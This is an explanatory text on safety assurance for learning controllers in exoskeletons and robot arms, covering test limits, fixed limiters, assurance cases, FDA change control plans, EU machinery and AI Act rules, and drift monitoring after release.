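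Treating the changing failure rate as one more unknown doesn't help either. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a rate that varies over time needs even more testing, because testers have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission.

Resetting the controller would partly solve the problem. Ladkin accepts that software can meet the condition on history if it returns to a defined initial state, in which case everything between one reset and the next counts as a single trial. A maker could therefore count each session as a trial if the exoskeleton always started with the same parameters, however much it learned during the session. About 3,000 sessions without a dangerous failure would show a risk below one in a thousand per session, provided the sessions resembled later use. However, the wearer would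 lose the benefit of earlier learning at each reset, and the result would still fall far short of PL d.

### Testing the part that stays fixed

A fixed safety layer is much easier to test than the controller behind it. Suppose a limiter receives a torque command as one of 4,096 values and the wearer's position in the stride as one of 100, and passes or reduces the command. At 1,000 tests a second, a computer can try all 409,600 possible inputs in under seven minutes, but no one could try every possible input to a neural network that reads a second of sensor data.

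Exhaustive testing works here because the limiter has no memory. If it also restricted how fast torque may rise, its output would depend on the previous torque, and the number of cases would grow to about 1.7 billion, which would take 19 days to test. Designers who want strong evidence therefore have a reason to keep the limiter simple. Exhaustive testing covers only the logic, so the maker still needs to calculate the hardware's performance level and test the sensors with fault injection.

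*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a way to combine a complex channel with a simple one that may be free of faults. The probability of a dangerous failure is at most the probability that the complex channel fails multiplied by the probability that the simple one has any fault. If the controller, which is the complex channel, commands something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and the probability of a flaw in the limiter, which is the simple one, is one in 1,000, the upper bound is one in a million per hour. Testers could support the controller's failure rate with about 3,000 hours of operation without a dangerous command, which is feasible for a fleet of prototypes.

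The second number is a judgement, and an assessor's doubts about the controller and the limiter are rarely independent. If the designers misunderstood how stroke survivors walk, both could be wrong for the same wearer.

The records from such tests also need enough detail to distinguish between types of error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use the example of a vehicle's safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log gave only the total of four errors, an assessor could not tell whether the monitor had missed four dangers or none. They show that even assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can make dangerously optimistic claims. A safe outcome after the monitor intervenes also does not prove that the intervention was necessary,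 so testers may need to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

### Why earlier hours may not count after an update

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the usual rule that reliability testing must use the same version of the system that the reliability claim covers. An update that fixes one fault can introduce another, and a failure-free record from before the update provides no information about the new fault.

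Strictly applying the rule to Song and Kang's exoskeleton would restart the count of hours every 3.3 seconds. Ignoring the rule would be just as unreasonable, because the maker could then count hours from a controller that had since changed completely. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises this all-or-nothing choice and proposes giving old evidence partial credit.

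One example is a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. The assessor starts 80 per cent confident that the car's failure rate is very low in each season, and 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The calculation uses the least favourable assumptions that fit those beliefs. After 200 summer scenarios without failure, the assessor can be 84.4 per cent confident that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without failure raises this to 89.9 per cent. Those winter scenarios add only as much confidence as about 120 more summer ones would, and further winter driving adds less and less.

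The software stayed the same in this example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies a related method to new versions of a vehicle. In both cases the assessor needs a reason to believe that the new situation is no worse than the old one, which is uncertain when a controller has just learned something from one wearer.

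A maker can avoid much of the problem by collecting operating hours for the fixed layer. If an update changes the gait network but not the limiter, evidence about the limiter's hardware and logic still applies. The limiter's field record should be interpreted more cautiously, because the new network may send it commands that the old one rarely produced.

### Assurance cases and AMLAS

Engineers use an assurance case to explain why test results support the conclusion that a machine is safe enough. It consists of a claim (such as "the arm will not injure a worker's hand"), an argument that divides the claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each smaller claim. When the claim concerns safety, engineers also call it a safety case, which Hawkins and colleagues define as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", for a given application and environment. Engineers often draw the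 argument as a diagram so that a reviewer can see which claim depends on which test.

AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, applies this approach to machine-learning components in six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. Turn them into requirements that engineers can measure on the model.
3. Specify and check the data.
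4. Train the model and record the choices made.
5. Verify it on data that the developers have not seen.
6. Install it in the machine, test it there and monitor the assumptions.

The second stage turns a vague aim into a testable requirement. In one of their examples, a car has to identify pedestrians in their correct position from 50 metres away. For the model, this becomes a requirement that the box it draws around a pedestrian be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. Somebody has to justify the 10 per cent limit, because if it is too generous, the model can meet its requirement while the car still fails to place pedestrians correctly.

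*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a learned component in a pedestrian emergency braking system and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from the AMLAS process. That is a lot of work for one component, and AMLAS requires repeating the deployment stage for every update.

AMLAS mainly addresses models that learn from labelled examples before use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to controllers that learn by trial and error. These controllers generate their own data as they act, so the adapted method replaces fixed datasets with plans for training, internal testing and independent verification. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated vehicle that has to reach its goal with a probability of at least 60 per cent. The example shows how to organise the argument, but its target is far too low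 for a machine physically coupled to a person. Both methods also assume that developers train the model before deploying it, so learning on the device needs an additional argument that covers every form the model could take as it learns.

### A short case for a hip exoskeleton

Suppose a maker sells a hip exoskeleton to stroke survivors who can stand and walk slowly without help. The controller learns when in each stride to start pushing. A separate limiter, which the learning software cannot change, caps the torque at 8 newton-metres and allows a push only during a fixed window of the stride. The limiter uses switches under the heels, not the learned estimate, to determine the position in the stride, and it removes the torque if the switch signals are implausible.

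The main claim is that, on level indoor floors, no timing the controller can learn creates an unacceptable risk of falling. The argument is that every push stays inside the window, and that wearers can tolerate both any push inside it and the loss of the push. The participant numbers below are invented for the example.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The limiter blocks every push that is too strong or outside the window | Tests of all input combinations; faults injected into the heel switches; PL d calculation for the hardware | The switches may misread a shuffling gait |
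| **Weakest link:** intended wearers can tolerate any push inside the window | Simulation and dummy tests across the window; 30 stroke survivors in a harness, with no falls or rescues at any timing | Thirty people cannot represent all stroke gaits |
| Wearers can tolerate a sudden loss of torque | Power cuts at ten points in the stride, with the same 30 people | Long-term users may come to rely on the help |
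| People use the device as the maker assumes | Fit check, reset for each new wearer, observation in homes | Stairs, loose carpets and tiredness |

The claim about tolerable pushes is the weakest because engineering work on the limiter cannot support it. With 30 people tested and no falls, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of wearers who would fall in the same test is still almost 10 per cent. The harness may also make people walk more confidently than they would at home.

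The trial would reveal more if the maker measured how much each push disturbs the wearer's balance instead of counting falls. One possible measure is the swing in angular momentum that Tagliaferri and Kang used. If even the worst-timed push disturbed each of the 30 people less than their own ordinary variation from stride to stride, that would be considerably stronger evidence than an absence of falls. Otherwise, the maker could lower the torque cap or narrow the window, though either change would reduce the assistance somewhat.

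This safety case holds even if the controller learns poor timing. The device would then be less helpful, but the limiter would keep the push inside the tested window. Without the limiter, the maker would have to show that the controller never learns a harmful timing for any wearer, which would again require millions of hours of testing.

### Cases written to fit the conclusion

A maker who has already decided that a device is safe can usually find an argument for it. In the exoskeleton example, the maker could recruit 30 people with unusually good balance, leave carpets out of the tests and still produce a convincing table of results. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was already safe because it had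 flown successfully for about 30 years.

One response is to separate the people who build the controller from those who check it. AMLAS requires that verification be sufficiently independent of development and that developers not see the verification data. This prevents them from tuning the model to the test, but a company can still choose a convenient safety claim.

Another safeguard is to make the people who write a safety case argue against it. Assurance 2.0, which Salako and Muhammad describe as calling for more rigorous and continuous assurance, requires them to explicitly address defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. For the limiter, a defeater could be that a wearer who drags one foot never releases the heel switch. The maker then has to test the limiter with such wearers, exclude them or record the doubt as unresolved. The writers can still pick defeaters that are easy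 to answer, so an outside reviewer, ideally a therapist who knows how patients walk, should add others.

Stating confidence as a number makes overstatement easier to detect. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that expert judgement will always be part of safety cases and that its uncertainty needs formal treatment. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent confident that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours. If the remaining 1 per cent covers a mistake in the argument that would allow one failure in 1,000 hours, that possibility alone contributes an average of one failure in 100,000 hours, ten times the claimed limit. Finding the mistake would change this figure, but more testing of the limiter would barely affect it.

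The objection applies at least as strongly to a bare declaration of conformity or a completed checklist, which gives a reviewer less reasoning to challenge. For the exoskeleton, a reviewer could ask what result in the 30-person trial would have made the maker narrow the window, and whether anyone had written that down before the trial.

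## Approving and monitoring changes after release

A safety case covers the controller that the maker tested. If an update or on-device learning changes the controller after sale, someone has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. For the hip exoskeleton in the previous example, the decision could go three ways:

| Change | Decision | What the maker does |
|---|---|---|
| Peak torque rises from 5 to 6 newton-metres, after tests up to 8 | Inside the range already assessed | Records the change |
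| The maker retrains the gait network by a method the regulator has approved | Planned and authorised in advance | Follows the plan, then releases the update |
| The maker adds stair climbing | New | Has the device assessed again |

A maker can easily get the first decision wrong, because usually nobody outside the company checks it. Suppose the tests covered strong short pushes and weak long ones. A strong long push would be within the tested range for both strength and length, but the combination would be untested. The maker needs to either test it or have a reason to believe it is no worse than the combinations already tested.

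### Change plans in the United States

A manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the FDA before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the agency authorise such changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which it reviews together with the device. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A plan has three parts, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

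The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify. It states how often they will happen, whether a person approves each one or software applies it automatically, and whether all devices change in the same way (a global change) or individual devices change differently (a local change). For an exoskeleton, the possibilities look like this:

| | Global | Local |
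|---|---|---|
| Manual | Engineers approve a retrained network for every device | A therapist approves new settings for one patient |
| Automatic | Software tests a new network and sends it to every device | The device learns from its own wearer |

On-device learning makes changes that are automatic and local. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the previous edition, accepts such changes in principle but notes that they add complexity. It suggests that makers limit what automatic updates can do, and asks them to explain which local conditions justify a local change.

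The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out each change, including data collection, retraining, testing and release. The developers must not have access to the test data, and the maker must set the acceptance criteria in advance. If a new version does not meet the criteria, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. The maker may repeat the test only if the cause of the failure lies outside the plan.

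The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then of all the changes together. It also has to consider effects on the hardware. For example, a network that recognises walking sooner might make an exoskeleton push more often, which would heat the motors and increase the average load on the skin.

### When a change falls outside the plan

The plan covers only the changes it lists, made by the methods it describes. The FDA gives the example of software that recommends ventilator settings. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the software for patients with a particular condition at individual sites, without a new submission if the maker follows the protocol. In a second version of the example, the maker has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the correct answer). The retraining then needs a new submission, even though the plan lists it.

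The same problem could arise with Song and Kang's exoskeleton, which used force plates in a treadmill to mark each heel strike. If a plan named force plates as the reference and the home version used shoe switches instead, the maker would depart from the plan even if the learning software stayed the same.

Changes also have to keep the device within its intended use. For example, a plan for an exoskeleton that helps people who can stand could not extend its use to people who cannot. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission. In the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff said that a plan applies to the version of the device it was authorised with, so a maker who significantly changes the device in a way the plan does not cover has to establish the plan again.

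If a maker departs from its plan, the device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded under US law, and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order. Makers therefore have a reason to write narrow plans that they are sure they can follow.

The labelling should state that the device contains machine learning and has an authorised plan. After an update, it should describe the change, the evidence for it and the device's current performance. It should not describe improvements that the user's version lacks, so a clinic with two exoskeletons running different software versions may need two sets of instructions.

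The law also stops planned changes from passing into another maker's device without review. A competitor claiming equivalence to a device with a change plan must compare its own device with the version from before any planned changes. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### Does any exoskeleton have an authorised plan?

The FDA authorised no change plan for Eve, Atalante X or a Lifeward exoskeleton that it cleared in March 2025. Its record for EksoNR also lists none, but that clearance dates from 2020, before the law on change plans. The agency's overview of powered exoskeletons lists nine clearances for six companies, so the records for other devices might include a change plan.

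An exoskeleton maker may not need a plan if it rarely changes the controller. When the 2024 guidance came out, Healthcare Dive reported that medical devices using AI were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time. A maker without a plan may also have proposed one and withdrawn it, since the FDA can clear a device after the maker withdraws a plan with unresolved problems. Whatever the reason, exoskeleton makers have no obvious public example to copy.

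### Substantial modification of machinery

In Europe, the maker of an industrial arm or a workplace exoskeleton has to apply a different test. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change after sale that meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
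- It requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes a substantial change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment. For example, a factory might install new planning software that lets its robot arm reach a seated worker's face. If the factory has to add a scanner and connect it to the safety controller, it becomes the manufacturer. If lowering an existing speed limit is enough, the change is not substantial on a literal reading, even though it created a new hazard, because it requires no new protective device. The factory must still protect its workers under employment law, but it does not need a new conformity assessment.

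The test is stricter for importers and distributors. They become the manufacturer if they modify a product in a way that might affect compliance, whether or not it then needs new guards. A consumer who installs unofficial software on their own hiking exoskeleton does not become its manufacturer, even if the software makes it dangerous.

A manufacturer can avoid the first condition by planning its updates. This resembles an American change plan, but the FDA reviews each plan before authorising it, whereas most machinery manufacturers assess their own products and therefore their own plans. Even after a planned update, the machine must still meet the health and safety requirements, but an authority may not discover a poor plan until an inspection or an accident.

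### When the machine modifies itself

The definition of a substantial modification does not specify who must make the change, so it could include a change that the machine learns. However, the duties apply to the "natural or legal person" who carries out the modification, so they cannot apply to the robot itself. If a robot arm learned a dangerous movement that nobody planned, one could argue that the factory made the change by supplying the data, or that the manufacturer made it by supplying the learning software.

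It makes more sense to treat the dangerous movement as a defect in the original machine. If the arm learned the movement in normal use, the arm probably never met the Machinery Regulation's requirements for learning machines, and the manufacturer has to correct or recall it. The factory is responsible only if it did something the manufacturer could not reasonably foresee, such as disabling the limits on learning.

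A manufacturer can support a narrow statement of how the controller may adapt much more easily than a broad one. A narrow statement might promise that learning can move the start of a push by at most 5 per cent of the stride. Writing that the controller "may adapt in any way" would trivially make every change foreseen, but the manufacturer would then need a risk assessment of every way the controller could adapt.

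### What the machine has to record

Two record-keeping rules in the Machinery Regulation could help investigators reconstruct a change. The control system must log interventions and the safety software versions uploaded after sale, and keep the log for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep it for one year. The European Union also requires machines to identify the software they need to operate safely and to collect evidence of changes to their software or configuration.

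These rules fit conventional updates better than learning. Nobody uploads a new version when a controller learns on the device, so the five-year log could list a single version while the behaviour changed thousands of times. The one-year record covers safety systems, so it might leave out a gait network that performs a task but has no safety function. The requirement to collect evidence of configuration changes may cover some of what these records miss, but it doesn't specify how much detail to keep.

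Limited storage space doesn't justify keeping less data. If an exoskeleton saved the torque and the wearer's position in the stride 100 times a second, using eight bytes each time, two hours of walking a day would produce about 2.1 gigabytes a year. Saving 1,000 learned parameters every 3.3 seconds, the rate at which Song and Kang's device updates, would add about 3 gigabytes. Both would fit on a cheap memory card.

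Access to the logs is a bigger problem, because these provisions give an injured worker no right to see the data. The law requires both logs only so that the manufacturer can demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. A manufacturer who wants to use similar data to detect drift should set up that monitoring separately, with rules on who may see information about a person's movements.

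### Changes to medical devices in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no general system like the American change plan. The manufacturer must tell its notified body about certain planned changes, and the details depend on the risk class and the type of certificate. If the notified body examined a specimen of the device, for example, it must also approve changes that may affect conformity with the safety and performance requirements.

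The term "significant change" applies only to older devices that manufacturers may still sell under certificates from the previous law. A significant change in design or intended purpose ends that permission. Official EU guidance lists a changed algorithm as an example. It is less clear whether retraining a network without changing its structure counts, because the program stays the same but its behaviour may change a great deal.

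The AI Act deals with learning more directly. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But for a system that continues to learn after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. For a medical exoskeleton, a notified body would see that description, so the arrangement is closer to the American one than machinery law is. These duties start in August 2028 unless the EU changes them again.

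A manufacturer selling in the US and the EU could use one plan for both, but would need to check the details separately. The FDA authorises particular methods, while the AI Act refers to changes in the system and its performance.

### A change plan for a gait classifier

Suppose the hip exoskeleton for stroke survivors contains a classifier, a network that detects whether the wearer is standing, walking, turning or sitting down. The controller pushes only during walking, so the most dangerous mistake is to classify sitting down as walking. The fixed limiter from the safety case still caps the torque at 8 newton-metres and restricts pushes to a tested part of the stride. The maker wants to retrain the classifier about twice a year. The numbers in the plan are invented for illustration.

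| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | New network parameters; start of the push between 40 and 50 per cent of the stride |
| Fixed parts | Sensors, network structure, list of activities, limiter and intended wearers |
| Test set | Recordings from 60 stroke survivors at three clinics, with 50 sit-downs each, never used for training |
| Acceptance | Accuracy at most one percentage point below both the original and the current version; at least 90 per cent for every wearer; no sit-down mistaken for walking |
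| Staged release | 10 devices for two weeks, 100 for four weeks, then all 1,000 |
| Rollback | The previous version stays on the device and returns only while the wearer is seated with the motors off |
| Stop | Any fall that the update may have caused, or 13 near-falls in the second stage |

Comparing an update with the original version matters as much as comparing it with the current one, and the FDA recommends both. If each update only had to come within one percentage point of the version before it, ten updates could lower the accuracy from 95 to 85 per cent without any of them failing the test.

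The test set contains 3,000 sit-downs by 60 wearers. If the sit-downs were independent and the classifier made no mistakes, the rule of three would put its error rate below about one in 1,000. The sit-downs are not independent, because one person tends to sit down in much the same way each time. To account for differences between wearers, the rule has to be applied to the 60 people instead. Even if the classifier worked well for all of them, it could still work badly for up to 5 per cent of similar people.

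Repeated use also weakens a test set. If an inadequate version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the maker tests 20 such versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The maker should therefore log every attempt and regularly replace some of the recordings in the test set.

Recordings cannot show how a wearer reacts when the new version pushes at a different moment. The FDA asks makers to consider whether stored data are enough or someone has to test the device. Here, a few stroke survivors should try the new version in a harness before the staged release begins.

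### What a staged release can detect

If each person walks for ten hours a week, the first stage provides only 200 hours of use. A fault that causes one near-fall in 1,000 hours would have an 18 per cent chance of appearing in that time. The first stage can therefore reveal gross errors, such as a version that fails to start, but would probably miss rarer ones.

The second stage provides 4,000 hours. If wearers normally have two near-falls in 1,000 hours, the maker should expect eight. A harmless update would still produce 13 or more, and so trigger the stop rule, about 6 per cent of the time. If the update doubled the rate, the rule would stop it 81 per cent of the time. Almost one in five such updates would still reach everyone, so counting has to continue after the full release. With 1,000 devices in use, a week provides 10,000 hours, and a doubled rate would soon become obvious.

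Rollback matters most when the maker doesn't yet know how to fix a fault. Mobius Mobility recalled its self-balancing iBOT wheelchairs in April 2025 and first warned customers by telephone. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iBOT PMD* (2025), the company wrote to them 11 days later that a correction was still in development. The record does not mention returning to an earlier software version. That may have been impossible, for instance if the older version had the same fault, but a maker should find out before release whether the previous version can be restored safely.

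After two months with an exoskeleton update, a wearer may have adapted to the new timing, so rolling back to the old version could feel unfamiliar and disturb their balance. The maker should test the switch in both directions and have someone nearby when the wearer takes the first steps after it.

### Where the plan breaks down with on-device learning

If the classifier learns from each wearer instead of receiving two updates a year, fixed software can still enforce the permitted range for the start of the push. The network's parameters have no comparable range, because the effect of changing one depends on all the others. A small change might do nothing, or it might make the classifier mistake sitting down for walking.

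A test set is also inadequate for classifiers that keep updating on each device. If the classifier updated every 3.3 seconds, 1,000 devices would produce about 1.1 million versions in one hour of walking, too many to try on volunteers. A device could run each new version on stored recordings before using it, but those recordings come from other people. It would also have to rely on its own sensors to label new data. If a heel switch reported every step late, the device would train and test the classifier using the same wrong labels.

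A staged release no longer limits the number of people at risk, because every device changes at once and in its own way. The maker can still introduce the learning method in stages to see how it behaves with a small group of wearers, but it may behave differently with the next wearer.

The stop rule fails for a similar reason. At two near-falls in 1,000 hours, a person who walks ten hours a week has a near-fall about every 50 weeks. Even if near-falls became ten times as frequent on that person's device, the first would take about five weeks on average. Combining data from all devices would reveal a generally poor learning method, but one device that had learned something harmful could easily go unnoticed.

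Only rollback needs almost no change, provided the device saves earlier parameters. The device also has to choose which parameters to restore. If a sensor has been drifting for a month, yesterday's parameters may be nearly as bad as today's, so the device should always keep the parameters it had when it left the factory or the clinic.

A maker could fix many of the plan's problems by slowing the learning down. The exoskeleton could collect data during the day, train a new version while it charges, test that version on stored recordings and activate it the next morning. This would cut the number of changes from over a thousand per hour of walking to at most one a day, each logged. The regulator would then authorise the learning method, its limits and the overnight test rather than every result. The wearer's reaction would remain unresolved, and the maker can cover it only by showing that people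 tolerate any push the limiter allows.

### Signs of drift

Drift is a gradual change in the controller, the sensors or the person that makes earlier evidence less relevant. Even a frozen controller can become less suitable, for example as a stroke survivor recovers and walks faster. These signs are worth monitoring:

| Sign | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The limiter blocks more commands | Poor learning or a failing sensor | Pause learning and restore an accepted version |
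| Pushes start earlier or later than at release | Poor learning, or a change in the wearer's gait | Therapist checks the timing |
| Pushes last longer | Learning that favours more assistance | Check the skin and the average load |
| An arm makes more protective stops | A new path or new habits at the bench | Integrator reviews the path |
| A wearer uses the device less | Discomfort that nobody has reported | Call the wearer |

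The limiter's record is especially useful because the limiter does not learn. If it blocked one push in 1,000 at release and blocks one in 100 three months later, the wearer's safety depends much more on the limiter than before, which is a reason to act even if the wearer has noticed nothing and no one has been hurt.

The alarm level must take into account how many devices are in use. If the push starts on average at 45 per cent of the stride, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points from one stride to the next, the average of 100 independent strides has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. An alarm that sounds when this average shifts by three times that value, or 0.6 points, in either direction would sound by chance in 0.27 per cent of batches. At 3,000 strides a day, one device would produce a false alarm about every 12 days, but 1,000 devices would produce about 80 a day, and the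 maker's staff would soon ignore them.

If the alarm required two successive batches to be off in the same direction, false alarms would fall to about one every nine days across all 1,000 devices. Real strides are not fully independent, so false alarms would be more frequent than this calculation suggests. The maker should therefore set the final level from field data.

The weekly comparison has to use the timing at release as its baseline, not the previous week's average. If the timing of the push drifted by half a percentage point a week, a week-to-week comparison with a threshold of 0.6 points would never detect the drift, even though the push would be five points off after ten weeks.

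### Near misses, complaints and new force measurements

Sensors can't detect everything, so makers also need reports from people. For a robot arm, a near miss could be a worker pulling a hand away or pressing the emergency stop. For an exoskeleton, it could be a companion catching the wearer. A button that saves the last few minutes of data would be much easier to use than a form, and would preserve the controller's learned parameters before they changed again.

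The number of reports is hard to interpret because it depends on how willing people are to report. Near-miss reports at a workplace may rise because the robot has become less safe or because a better supervisor has made people more willing to report. Companies should therefore read individual reports for new kinds of events and use automatic records, such as protective stops per hour, to judge trends.

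Complaints can reveal harm that does not show up in a torque log. A wearer who says the strap "pulls" may be describing a misaligned joint or a push that now lasts longer. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep a register of complaints if necessary. For an adaptive machine, each entry needs the same record of learned parameters as an injury report. Some wearers cannot feel their legs, so a lack of complaints from them means little without skin checks.

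An integrator should measure an arm's contact force again when the arm's behaviour leaves the tested range, and also at regular intervals, because padding hardens and brakes wear. If the force was 20 per cent below the limit at installation, a 25 per cent increase in speed would bring it to the limit. The integrator might therefore set an alarm for a 10 per cent increase in speed, and a separate alarm for controller stiffness.

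### Who has to act

An alarm is useless if everyone assumes that someone else will deal with it. A monitoring plan should name one person for each response:

| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| Worker, wearer or companion | Stops using the machine when it behaves strangely, and reports it |
| Employer or clinic | Takes the machine out of service and saves the data |
| Integrator or therapist | Checks the path, fit, settings and contact forces |
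| Manufacturer | Finds the cause, looks for other affected machines, and corrects or recalls them |

European Union machinery rules require a manufacturer to take corrective action immediately if it has reason to believe that a machine does not comply. If the machine presents a risk, the manufacturer must also immediately inform the authorities in each member state where it supplied the machine. A distributor with reason to believe that a machine does not comply must make sure that someone takes the necessary action.

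This duty could discourage monitoring, because a company that never looks for drift has less reason to believe anything is wrong. Regulators can reduce this risk by asking for the monitoring plan before sale. The FDA already does something similar with change plans, asking how the maker will track adverse events for different versions, notice worse performance in particular groups of patients, and decide when to return to an earlier version.

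### Should a safety function learn on the device?

Opponents of on-device learning in safety functions can cite the millions of test hours that PL d requires and the European ban on hazardous learned changes. To comply with that ban, the manufacturer would have to account for data from a broken sensor, an unusual visitor or someone trying to mislead the machine.

A ban would also restrict many machines relatively little, because an arm could still learn its task within fixed limits. After an accident, investigators would know exactly which safety software had been running.

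The argument for allowing some learning is that fixed protection can also fail. For example, the hip exoskeleton's heel switches may give the wrong stride position for a person who drags one foot. A limiter that adjusted the switch threshold to the wearer might protect them better. The same applies to someone whose gait changes during recovery, because a fixed safety function becomes less effective as their gait changes.

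This is a good argument for adapting the threshold, but a weaker one for letting the device do it alone. A therapist could adjust the threshold at the first fitting, check it with a few supervised steps and lock it until the next appointment. That would help the person who drags a foot without letting the safety function change at home. It would work less well for someone whose condition varies from hour to hour or who lives far from a clinic.

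A possible compromise is to let a safety function learn only to be more cautious. A robot arm could learn to slow down earlier near a particular worker, but never later than its fixed setting. This works for many arms because a slower approach rarely creates a hazard. It is less reliable for exoskeletons, where a lower torque limit may protect one wearer from a stumble but leave another without enough support to stand.

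Given the evidence so far, a ban on learning after release is the better default for neural networks that perform safety functions. None of the experiments with learning exoskeletons lasted long enough, or included enough people with impaired movement, to support an exception. Tuning one or two settings is different, because a tester can try the whole range in advance. A maker could reasonably let the device adjust a heel-switch threshold between two tested values, if every value in between is safe for every intended wearer and the device returns to the therapist's setting whenever its sensors disagree.
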